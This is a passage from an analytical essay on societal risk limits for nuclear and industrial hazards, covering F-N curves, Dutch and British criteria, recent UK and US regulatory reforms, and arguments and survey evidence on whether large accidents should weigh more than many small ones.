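The average American reactor in the 1975 study would have failed the Dutch test. Its frequency for 900 early deaths is 10⁻⁸ per year, but the Dutch line allows only 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, and at 3,300 deaths its frequency is 11 times what the line allows. The reactor is also at least ten times above the British objective, because the study includes an accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year that causes about 5,100 later cancers. Whether it also exceeds the British upper limit depends on how often smaller accidents cause 100 deaths, a figure the published summary does not give.

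### Which deaths count

At Chernobyl in 1986, two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. All of them were on the site. The Dutch definition counts only immediate deaths outside the site, so the worst reactor accident in history would not appear on the F-N graph.

Estimates of deaths from later cancers are far higher. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and the affected governments estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. A year later the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. Nobody can tell these cancers from any others, so analysts use radiation doses and the linear no-threshold model to calculate the number of deaths. The model assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose.

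*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report for the British government, gives the usual estimate that each millisievert (mSv) of radiation raises a person's chance of a fatal cancer by about 0.005 percentage points. At this rate, an accident that gives two million people 1 mSv each causes 100 calculated deaths, enough to count under Target 9. Yet the average person in Britain already receives 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, so the extra dose to each person equals less than five months of ordinary exposure.

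The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, warns against adding up many people's very small doses to estimate deaths. *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (Nuclear News, 2025) describes an Idaho National Laboratory report that goes further, arguing that studies have consistently failed to show significant health effects below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly. If that is right, many of the deaths in a British calculation would never happen. But small effects are hard to detect where cancer is common, so the lack of a significant result does not prove that there is no harm.

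Nobody died of radiation sickness after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but Ten Hoeve and Jacobson calculated in 2012 that it would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. This range includes the British threshold of 100 deaths, so even after an accident, analysts may be unable to say whether it was large enough to fall under Target 9.

The evacuation caused more deaths than this central estimate. More than 50 hospital patients and care home residents died during it or soon afterwards. Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. Some of these people were fleeing damage from the earthquake and tsunami, but the reactors caused most of the long-term evacuation.

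The British, Dutch and American limits count only deaths from radiation, so they leave out deaths caused by evacuation. ONR's 2026 draft, for example, lets companies take account of measures that reduce people's dose if they can make a satisfactory case for them. A plan to move a town quickly then lowers the calculated death toll, even if hospital patients would die on the journey. The reduction can be large. In 2012 the NRC published new analyses of Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants from the 1975 study, and found essentially no risk of early deaths, largely because releases would be slow enough for people to leave first.

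### Britain's review of tolerable risk

In February 2025 the British government announced a taskforce to speed up the approval of new reactors. John Fingleton, a former chief of the Office of Fair Trading, led it, and its final report in November made 47 recommendations.

Fingleton's main example of excessive caution concerned normal operation, not accidents. ONR divided HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million per year by the cancer risk of 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv) and got 0.02 mSv per year as its objective for people near a nuclear site, less than a hundredth of the dose people receive anyway. ONR described its objectives as a guide to where inspectors should stop looking, but according to Fingleton, companies and regulators treated them as real targets, which raised costs with no meaningful benefit to health.

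He recommended that the government, not regulators, define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, because this depends on how society values the benefits and risks. He said regulators should then treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were strong reasons against it, and review all their numerical targets. He accepted that some targets reflect the possibility of a disaster and public concern about it, but did not exempt them from the review.

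The UK government agreed only in part. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised an independent panel to define the terms by June. The panel would examine how the industry applies the tolerability framework, but could not reopen the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model. The method of calculating later cancers will therefore stay the same.

ONR published its new draft principles on 27 July, before it had the panel's findings. The draft, ONR (2026), raises the lower level for public exposure in normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv per year. By the calculation that produced the old figure, the new level corresponds to a risk of five in a million, but the draft still lists one in a million as the boundary of the broadly acceptable band. ONR justifies the new figure by citing how accurately doses can be measured in practice and the doses around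 existing and modern plants.

ONR did not change the values in Risk Indicator 9, but its draft changes what the lower one means. Under the 2014 principles, a company that met the objective of 10⁻⁷ per year for the risk of 100 deaths still had to make further improvements if they were reasonably practicable. That legal duty remains, but the draft renames the objective a "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to seek improvements once the risk is credibly below it.

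Under the draft, a company also could not justify a short period of high risk by the yearly average alone. For example, if a site runs for one month at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per year for accidents with 100 deaths, that month adds only about 8 × 10⁻⁶ to the yearly total, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁵.

The government's definition of tolerable risk was more than 90 days late by the end of September, according to an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). ONR plans to publish its final principles by the end of 2026 and to update the risk framework once it has the panel's findings. *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the government expects to finish all the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary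 laws in time.

### The American rule for new reactors

On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that took effect on 29 April. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the older rules. Those are largely tailored to big reactors cooled by ordinary water, according to another law firm's briefing, Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Congress had asked in 2019 for rules that would suit any technology.

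The NRC's surrogates for its safety goals have the same limitation. "Core damage" describes solid fuel that overheats and melts, so it means little for a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt. NRC staff first wanted to write the two 0.1% goals into Part 53 itself, but in 2024 the commissioners told them to remove the goals. The draft that the NRC published for comment that October instead required applicants to propose their own measures of a plant's total risk, with a target for each, for the NRC to judge. This lets the measure fit the design, but plants could be harder to compare if their applicants used different measures.

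For new designs, the industry had already developed a method that the NRC endorsed in 2020. It plots the frequency of each accident against the radiation dose at the site boundary, with a target line that falls as the dose rises. Like Farmer's graph, it does not count deaths, so the target is the same however many people live nearby. The method also includes a check against the 1986 goals, which limit individual risk too.

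In summer 2026 the NRC proposed changes to its radiation protection rules, in response to an order from President Trump to reconsider the science behind them. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the proposal would greatly weaken the standards. The NRC nevertheless kept the linear no-threshold model, which it described in the proposal as "the most appropriate model" for radiation protection, as quoted by the American Institute of Physics.

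## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

Suppose a regulator can prevent either one accident that would kill 100 people or 100 accidents that would kill one person each. Under a limit line with a slope exponent of 1, the two options count equally, but with an exponent of 2, preventing the large accident counts for much more. Both the Dutch government and HSE justified giving large accidents extra weight partly by the belief that the public is more averse to them.

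Psychologists and economists have tested this belief, mostly with surveys, and most of their results contradict it. Whether regulators should treat large accidents as worse is a separate, ethical question. Survey respondents may be wrong about what matters, or may overlook good reasons to be stricter about large accidents.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in their review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define this preference exactly. Among risks with the same expected number of deaths, they call a risk more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out. Suppose 100 people live near a plant. In one case, there is a 1% chance that an accident kills all of them. In the other, each person faces a separate 1% chance of dying. Both cases have one expected death. The chance that nobody dies is 99% in the first case and 37% in the second. The second case also has a 26% chance of two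 or more deaths, but practically no chance that everyone dies. Someone who is averse to large accidents prefers the second case.

### Harms beyond the deaths

Most arguments for aversion to large accidents concern the harm they do beyond the deaths themselves. If 100 people die in road crashes across a country, almost every town still has its doctors, teachers and firefighters. If the 100 all lived in one village of 400, the school might close and the survivors would lose many of the people who could have helped them recover.

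Organisations have the same problem. The US president and vice-president do not travel together, so that one crash cannot kill both. However, taking two flights almost doubles the chance of losing at least one of them. If each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, travelling separately gives about a two-in-a-million chance that at least one of them dies, and a one-in-a-trillion chance that both do.

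A large accident can also destroy trust in an industry and lead to new regulation. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, accept that accidents have such effects but deny that the number of deaths predicts them. At the time, many analysts scored an accident with N deaths as N^α, usually with α above 1. The three psychologists argue that no function of N is justified, partly because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. For example, very little radioactivity from Three Mile Island reached the public, yet the accident changed American nuclear regulation. N^α gives any accident with no deaths a score of zero.

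New regulation after an accident can do good or harm. If the accident reveals a real flaw, stricter rules may save lives that would have been lost after a less publicized accident. If the public overreacts, the new rules may cost more than they are worth, and preventing the accident would have avoided that cost. To count the effects of new regulation for or against a plant, a regulator would have to know in advance which of these will happen.

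Rheinberger and Treich point out that a firm may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a big accident. A company that can pay ten families but not 10,000 has too little financial reason to prevent the larger accident, so a regulator may need to be stricter about it even if every death counts the same. Some disasters would also damage the institutions meant to deal with them. The Maldives, for example, could hardly insure themselves fully against the sinking of their islands.

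Irreversibility matters most for the largest disasters. A country can recover from the loss of a hundred people, but a small nation that loses most of its population may never recover its language or its state, and human extinction would rule out recovery. Rheinberger and Treich describe how the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, a 50% chance of killing 400, and a certainty of killing 200. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because he thinks that losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

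His argument is much weaker for the accidents that regulators usually plot on F-N graphs. The Dutch line applied its exponent of 2 from ten deaths upwards, but an accident that kills 50 people instead of ten does not stop a country from functioning.

### Reasons to count each death equally

A person who dies in a disaster loses no more than a person who dies alone. On this view, a regulator should prevent as many deaths as possible, and aversion to large accidents can lead it to save fewer lives. Suppose the regulator can fund only one of two safety measures. The first removes a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an accident kills 100 people, which saves 0.01 lives a year on average. The second prevents one single-death accident every two years, which saves 0.5 lives a year. If the regulator weights accidents by raising the number of deaths to an exponent of 2, the large accident counts as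 100² = 10,000 deaths, so the first measure scores 1 per year and the second 0.5. Choosing the first measure saves one life per century on average instead of 50.

One large accident can also cause less grief than several small ones. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft to choose from, one with a fatal defect. If they take different planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all survive, and if they die, nobody in the family is left to mourn. Each person's chance of dying is one in four either way. Schelling thought society should encourage the family to take the same plane.

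In the conference talk *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that expected deaths don't settle how serious a risk is, because multiplying probabilities by outcomes leaves out who imposes the risk, who benefits from it and whether the people exposed have agreed to it. A polluting factory may benefit a whole country while its neighbours bear all the danger. He proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, so a company would have to justify exposing Ms Smith in particular, not just the risk in general. He also thinks the public is right to question whether to risk an improbable disaster at all.

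This is a good objection to relying on expected deaths alone, but it does not support a steep limit line. Ms Smith has the same right whether she has ten neighbours or 10,000. Her right is a reason to limit her individual risk and to give her a say in the decision.

Economists have also examined aversion to large accidents with social welfare functions, formulas that rank outcomes by the wellbeing of a society's members. Rheinberger and Treich apply several of them to an example with two people and a coin toss. In one version, the coin decides whether both live or both die. In the other, it decides which of the two dies. In both versions, each person has a 50% chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. The utilitarian formula, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, ranks the two versions equally, as do the usual formulas that give extra weight to the worse off.

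Suppose two people face either an accident that is certain to kill exactly one of them, with equal chances for each, or a 50% chance of an accident that kills both. Each person's risk of dying is 50% either way, so a formula that favours the single death must use the total death toll instead of adding up what happens to each person. Such a formula can select an option that everyone involved would reject. If the chance of the shared accident falls to 26%, both people would prefer it to the 50% risk they face in the other option. But with an exponent of 2, two deaths count as four, so the shared accident scores 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 and the certain single death scores 1. The formula selects the single death because its score is lower.

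Defenders of aversion can reply that a real disaster also harms people who were never at risk, while in the example nobody else is affected. But this reply appeals to the other harms of large accidents and gives no reason to count the deaths themselves as worse.

### How fairness can favour the large accident

A regulator who wants to spread risk equally can end up making large accidents more likely. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). If two people face independent risks of death that add up to 20%, the regulator can place the whole risk on one of them or give each 10%. The equal split creates a 1% chance that both die, which can't happen if one person bears all the risk.

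| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears 20%, the other 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Each bears 10% | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The fair option creates a 1% chance that both people die. The chance of two independent deaths is the product of the two risks, p₁ × p₂, which for a fixed total risk is greatest when the risks are equal. Equal sharing also raises the chance that nobody dies, so the expected number of deaths stays the same.

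If two deaths count as D times one death, the expected harm is

p₁ + p₂ + p₁p₂ × (D − 2)

A regulator who prefers equal risks must therefore use a D below 2, which means the second death adds less harm than the first. Keeney calls this attitude "risk prone". Aversion to large accidents requires a D above 2. With an exponent of 2, D is 4, and the expected harm is 0.22 for the fair option and 0.20 for the unfair one. A regulator who applied this exponent consistently would put the whole risk on one person.

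Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded from such conflicts in 1990 that a decision maker can minimize deaths, spread risk equally or avoid catastrophes, but can achieve only one of these goals. Rheinberger and Treich cite this conclusion.

According to *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, the economist and philosopher John Broome thought Keeney's idea of fairness unsuitable for anyone who cares whether people have equal chances beforehand. If a coin toss decides which of the two people bears the 20% risk, then before the toss each has a 10% chance of dying, and they can never both die. Keeney later worked with Robert Winkler on a model that includes both kinds of fairness. Their 1985 paper, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguishes the fairness of the process from the fairness of the resulting deaths. Residents near a chemical plant cannot usually draw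 lots, but the distinction shows that fairness and aversion to large accidents do not always conflict.

Keeney's proof also assumes that people's risks are independent. In a major accident they are not, because a single gas cloud, for example, can kill many people at once. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, a later paper by Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, extends the result to dependent risks. The conflict between risk equity and catastrophe aversion remains if moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one does not make their risks less dependent on each other.

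When the move does weaken that link, the conflict can disappear. Suppose a plant stands beside a northern village of 100 people, and any large release kills all of them. A second village of 100 lies to the south. If the plant moves to a point between them, and the wind is equally likely to carry the gas to either village, each bears half the risk that the northern one bore before. A large release still kills 100 people and is no more frequent, so the F-N curve stays the same, but the risk is spread more fairly.

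### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. In 13 of them, people on the whole preferred the risk with the more variable death toll, which means they accepted the chance of a large accident. Three results showed aversion to large accidents, and three were mixed.

In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

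Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that over 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than of accidents that kill 300, even though reducing the larger accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In a Swedish survey on road safety, Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found that the public also preferred to prevent frequent single-death accidents. Among public administrators, about 40% chose to prevent large accidents, about 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference.

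Rheinberger estimated the exponent directly in two experiments in 2010. In one, people repeatedly adjusted the death toll in one gamble until that gamble seemed as bad as another, and each answer became the starting point for the next question. Most people's answers implied an exponent below 1, as Abrahamsson and Johansson had found in 2006 with up to 1,000 deaths. In the other experiment, people chose between road-safety options that differed in the number of accidents and the number of deaths. The estimated exponent was 0.84, which means that an accident with six deaths counts as much as about 4.5 accidents with one death each.

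The main study of decision makers, by contrast, found strong aversion to large accidents. Hubert and colleagues (1991) interviewed 22 senior French public administrators and asked what probability of an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 1-in-10 chance of an accident with ten deaths. For 100 deaths, someone who counts every death equally would answer 1 in 100, and someone who applies an exponent of 2 to the number of deaths would answer 1 in 1,000. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution because these officials were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of the constraints of their jobs. Officials whom the public would blame for a disaster have a reason to fear it besides the number of deaths.

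Itaoka and colleagues (2006) also found aversion in a study of electricity generation. The study described possible nuclear accidents with 4,000 to 20,000 deaths, and people focused more on the number of deaths than on the probability. These accidents were much larger than those in the road studies, but nuclear power also frightens people in a way that driving does not, so the results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of dread.

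The remaining study that found aversion, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott's *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), tested Keeney's argument by comparing the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk for every member. For a group of 100, 100 of the 118 people surveyed accepted the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred to give everyone a 1-in-100 risk. Both samples were small and their answers conflicted, so they establish little about which option people generally prefer.

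### How much the surveys can prove

Not every study in the table tests attitudes to accident size. Keller and Sarin also told their 53 subjects about 100 islanders, half in the north and half in the south, who needed a scarce serum. An equal dose would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. Both options had ten expected deaths, and all but one of the subjects chose the equal dose.

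Rheinberger and Treich count choosing the equal dose as acceptance of large accidents, because it makes the death toll slightly more variable. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with the equal dose and 2.96 with the unequal one, a difference too small to notice. Keller and Sarin also asked which option was fairer, and the answers matched the choices almost perfectly, so the subjects were almost certainly choosing the option they thought fairer.

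Wording can also reverse the answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people are certain to die. The other offers a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When Druckman (2001) mentioned both the deaths and the survivors, 43% chose the certain result. Because these preferences can reverse with the wording, a regulator cannot derive an exponent from them.

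All these choices were hypothetical. Most people have never had to act as a safety regulator, and the researchers usually told participants to ignore costs. Most participants were American or European, and most questions involved fewer than 1,000 deaths.

People may also underestimate large losses. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people cared less about saving a given number of lives when more lives were at risk, which they called psychophysical numbing. If people accept large accidents because they cannot grasp what 1,000 deaths mean, their answers are a poor guide to policy. Sunstein feared that many people would rank his problem with 200 million possible deaths last for this kind of reason.

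Other answers may reflect a considered judgement. In follow-up questions, Rheinberger's subjects said planners should be accountable for many small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random. People who think this way may want governments to deal first with the deaths that happen every year, because they see those deaths as more preventable.

The surveys are therefore evidence against the claim that the public demands strict regulation of large accidents, but they do not show that regulators should be lenient about them.

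### What the exponent measures

Many authors call α a measure of risk aversion. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, argues that they have confused risk aversion with disaster aversion. The usual method scores a plant by multiplying the frequency of each accident by n^α, where n is its number of deaths, and adding up the results. Bedford shows that with α above 1, this score reflects aversion to disasters but neutrality towards risk.

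Economists call someone risk averse if, for example, they prefer losing five for certain to an even chance of losing nothing or ten. The exponent cannot represent that preference about the number of accidents. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants of the same design, and an accident at any of them could kill 100 people. If engineers know that the frequency is 10⁻⁴ per plant per year, the country should expect about five such accidents in 50 years.

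Suppose instead that the engineers suspect a hidden flaw in the design. There is an even chance that the flaw exists, in which case the frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Otherwise no accident can happen. The average frequency is still 10⁻⁴, so the score is unchanged whatever the value of α. But the country will have either no accidents or about ten. A risk-averse regulator would prefer a known frequency of 10⁻⁴, and no value of α reflects that preference.

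The exponent applies to each accident separately. With α = 2, ten accidents with ten deaths each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, while one accident with 100 deaths scores 10,000, although both cases total 100 deaths. The exponent therefore measures aversion to the size of single accidents. Bedford proposes a formula with one parameter for risk aversion and another for disaster aversion. This formula also responds to uncertainty about the frequencies.

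The Dutch rule E + kσ ≤ 100β, which leads to an exponent of 2, is closer to risk aversion in the economist's sense, because it limits how much the country's yearly number of deaths can vary. For rare and independent accidents, the variance of the yearly total is the sum of f × n², which is Bedford's score with α = 2. If a hidden flaw affects many plants, this formula underestimates the variance because the plants are no longer independent.

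Much of the worry about large accidents is about unreliable estimates, such as the 100-fold differences between teams in the EU benchmark. A steeper F-N line is a crude way to allow for this, because it tightens the limit by the same factor whether engineers know an accident's frequency well or are guessing.

### How far the evidence supports an exponent of 2

We can test whether an exponent is plausible by using it to convert one accident into an equivalent number of separate deaths. The table uses an exponent of 0.84 from Rheinberger's road experiment, which involved only small accidents, and 1.2 as an example of mild aversion.

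| Exponent | An accident with 10 deaths counts as | An accident with 100 deaths counts as | An accident with 1,000 deaths counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 7 deaths | 48 deaths | 331 deaths |
| 1 | 10 deaths | 100 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| 1.2 | 16 deaths | 251 deaths | 3,981 deaths |
| 2 | 100 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |

If each death counts equally, an exponent of 2 is right only if an accident with 100 deaths does other harm as bad as 9,900 more deaths. For the fireworks explosion in Enschede, which killed 22 people, the other harm would have to equal 462 more deaths. The explosion also destroyed a neighbourhood, which is a serious harm, but nobody has shown that it is as bad as 462 deaths.

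Fukushima comes closer to justifying an exponent of 2, because its indirect deaths may be many times its direct ones. But that exponent would count the roughly 130 eventual cancer deaths as 16,900, about seven times the total of those deaths and the 2,300 disaster-related ones. That total excludes the cost of the lost land. The contamination and the evacuation caused the indirect harm, so it would have been much the same if the radiation had killed nobody.

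The agreement among regulators is weak evidence that one large accident is worse than many small ones. Duijm found that European practice had converged on an exponent of 2, but Britain did not use it, and regulators who copy one another do not reach their conclusions independently.

The case for aversion is strongest for accidents that would destroy a community, bankrupt the firm responsible or overwhelm the institutions that have to respond. The point at which this happens depends on the size of the community and the firm, so a single exponent that starts at ten deaths everywhere fits badly. For smaller accidents, the ethical arguments and most of the surveys support an exponent close to 1. A regulator could then count evacuation, lost land and damage to trust as separate harms, following the advice of Slovic and his colleagues to look beyond the number of deaths. The regulator would then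 face the difficulty HSE described in 1988, when it found no agreed way to value those harms.

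## Where limit lines give inconsistent verdicts

A plant fails a societal limit if its F-N curve crosses the limit line at any number of deaths, even if the rest of the curve lies far below the line. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that this test can lead regulators to unreasonable conclusions, and that it is inconsistent because the same risk can pass or fail depending on how an analyst divides it up. They wanted regulators instead to minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents.

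### The one point that decides

To see how close a plant is to the limit, an analyst can divide the curve by the line at each number of deaths. Evans and Verlander call the highest of these ratios the intolerability measure, v:

v = highest value of F(N) / C(N)

Here C(N) is the limit line. If v is 1, the curve just touches the line, and if v is 4, the curve is four times as high as the line at its worst point. The table gives the ratios for the invented plant from the second section, first against the Dutch line for plants and then against HSE's working line.

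| Deaths | Frequency of that many or more | Ratio to 10⁻³/N² | Ratio to 10⁻²/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | line starts at ten deaths | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | line starts at ten deaths | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| 60 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 | 0.002 |

Against the Dutch line, v is 4, the ratio for the tank burst on a still night. Against the British line, v is 0.02, the ratio for all the fatal accidents together, most of which are hose failures that kill one person. The other ratios in each column don't affect the result.

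Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, explain that an operator who uses the limit line to choose between designs should pick the one with the lowest v. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, because it compares the options only by their worst values and picks the one whose worst value is least bad.

Suppose the operator of the invented plant can afford only one of two safety measures. The first would prevent the still-night burst, and the second would prevent the other four kinds of accident. The first would reduce expected deaths by 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year and lower v from 4 to 1.4. The second would reduce expected deaths by 3.24 × 10⁻⁴ per year, 16 times as much, but leave v at 4. The minimax rule therefore favours the first measure.

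A regulator who counts every death equally would find this unreasonable. But under the Dutch exponent, harm grows as the square of the number of deaths, so the still-night burst causes 60% of the plant's total harm and preventing it is the better choice.

Other results are unreasonable even when judged by the line's own exponent. One example is the comparison between a plant with only one possible accident, which kills 100 people with a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year, and a plant whose curve lies exactly on the Dutch line at every number of deaths.

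| | Plant with one accident | Plant on the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| v | 2 | 1 |
| Result | fails | passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.64 × 10⁻³ |
| Expected deaths per year, accidents with ten or more deaths | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sum of frequency × deaths², accidents with 10 to 1,000 deaths | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |

The plant that passes has 82 times the expected deaths of the plant that fails. If we leave out the small accidents that the Dutch line does not cover, it still has ten times as many. Even if we measure harm as the square of the deaths in each accident, it does five times as much harm. This happens because its curve lies on the limit line at every accident size, and v is 1 whether the curve touches the line at one point or at every point. The same effect explains the 7.5-fold difference that Høj found between two plants on a line with an exponent of 1.

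### Two tolerable systems combined

Evans and Verlander regard inconsistency as the more serious objection. They argue that if a regulator judges two systems tolerable separately, the two should be tolerable together, and that two intolerable systems should be intolerable together. If both systems are just tolerable, the combination should be just tolerable too, so its limit has to be the sum of the two separate limits.

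One counterexample uses the limit line C(n) = 1/n and frequencies chosen for easy arithmetic. The first system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. The second has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100 people. Both systems have v = 1, because 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. The limit for the two systems together is 2/n.

| Deaths | Ten-death system | Hundred-death system | Combined frequency | Combined limit | Ratio |
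|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The combined system has a v of 0.55, although it should be 1. At ten deaths, the ten-death system uses its whole allowance but the hundred-death system uses only a tenth of its own, and at 100 deaths the ten-death system uses none. When the limits are added, the combined system can use this spare allowance, so both kinds of accident could become 82% more frequent before it reached its limit. Expected deaths would then rise from 2 to 3.6 per year.

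Two intolerable systems can also become tolerable when combined. If both frequencies are 50% higher, at 0.15 and 0.015 per year, each system fails with a v of 1.5. Together they pass, because the frequency of ten or more deaths is 0.165 per year and the limit is 0.2. Two tolerable systems cannot become intolerable when their limits are added, because if each curve is below its own line at every number of deaths, the sum of the curves is below the sum of the lines.

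The extra room does not consistently reward diversification, which occurs because independent accidents at two plants make the yearly death toll less variable in proportion to its size. For two identical independent plants, the combined standard deviation, which the Dutch rule E + kσ ≤ 100β uses, is only 1.4 times that of one plant. Yet if each plant is on the limit line, the pair has a v of exactly 1 and gets no extra room. The extra room appears only when the two plants' curves come closest to the line at different numbers of deaths.

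### Splitting and merging companies

Regulators usually set a limit for each company or site, so the verdict depends on which company owns which activities. Jongejan reports that Evans and Verlander made this point with an example of two airlines that redistribute their activities. To illustrate with the numbers from their counterexample, suppose one airline flies only small aircraft and the other only large ones, and the regulator applies the line 1/n to each company.

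| Who flies what | Limit | Highest v |
|---|---|---|
| One airline flies all the small aircraft, the other all the large ones | 1/n for each | 1.00 |
| Each airline flies half of the small and half of the large aircraft | 1/n for each | 0.55 |
| One airline flies everything, with the two limits added | 2/n | 0.55 |
| One airline flies everything, with the ordinary limit | 1/n | 1.10 |

The same aircraft make the same flights in every row, and the expected number of deaths is two per year, but the result ranges from a clear pass to a failure. If both airlines are at their limit, swapping half their fleets lets them fly 82% more flights within it.

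For chemical plants, splitting a site is the more obvious tactic. Suppose a site has two tanks, and a burst at either would kill 100 people with a frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The combined frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ exceeds the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁷. If the owner transfers one tank to a new company, the regulator assesses two plants at 8 × 10⁻⁸ each and both pass, although the risk to the neighbours is the same as before.

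Dutch rules used to make this tactic unattractive. According to Jongejan, the limit on individual risk also protected people at neighbouring plants, so the two new companies would almost certainly have exceeded it and one would have had to close. The External Safety Decree dropped this protection in 2004.

A regulator could instead give each company a limit in proportion to its size. Jongejan suggests something similar for transport routes, using the quantity of hazardous material they carry. The owner of the two tanks would then gain nothing, because each new company would get half the old limit and v would stay at 1.6. The airlines could still gain by swapping aircraft, however, since that changes the mix of accidents and leaves each company's size alone. (Any limit that several AI developers share would raise the same question of who gets how much.)

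The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre transport routes under the Dutch limit of 10⁻²/N² per kilometre. On the first route, every kilometre is exactly on the line. On the second, one kilometre is at five times the limit and the other 24 have very little risk. The regulator accepts the first route and rejects the second. But the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year along the whole first route and only slightly above 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year along the second.

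The people beside the dangerous kilometre have a grievance, since they bear nearly all the risk of their route, and a limit on individual risk is the right way to protect them. But for the country as a whole, the route the regulator rejects is about five times safer.

Companies face a similar problem inside a single site. Many use layer of protection analysis, a simple method for working out how reliable safety systems must be, one accident scenario at a time. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, point out that the British criteria cover all the hazards at a site together, so a company must derive a stricter target for each scenario. If it applies HSE's fifty-death criterion directly to ten scenarios that each kill 50 people, each is allowed a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year, and the total for the site can reach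 1 in 500. The company can end up with a badly protected plant if the target is too lenient, or an expensive safety system it does not need if the target is too strict.

### Why no single line fits every plant

Jongejan finds a deeper problem by asking what a regulator would have to believe for a limit line to be right. Suppose a regulator considers a plant barely acceptable if each year it has a 0.01 probability of an accident with ten deaths and a 0.0001 probability of one with 100 deaths. A line fitted to the plant's F-N curve allows a yearly frequency of 0.0101 for accidents with ten or more deaths and 0.0001 for accidents with 100 or more.

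Now suppose the operator makes the 100-death accident impossible. The regulator could let the ten-death accident become somewhat more frequent and still have a plant that is no worse than before. If harm grows as the square of the number of deaths, the original plant's expected harm is

(0.01 × 10²) + (0.0001 × 100²) = 1 + 1 = 2

A plant with only the ten-death accident has the same expected harm at a probability of 0.02 per year, because 0.02 × 10² = 2. But the line allows a probability of only 0.0101, about half that.

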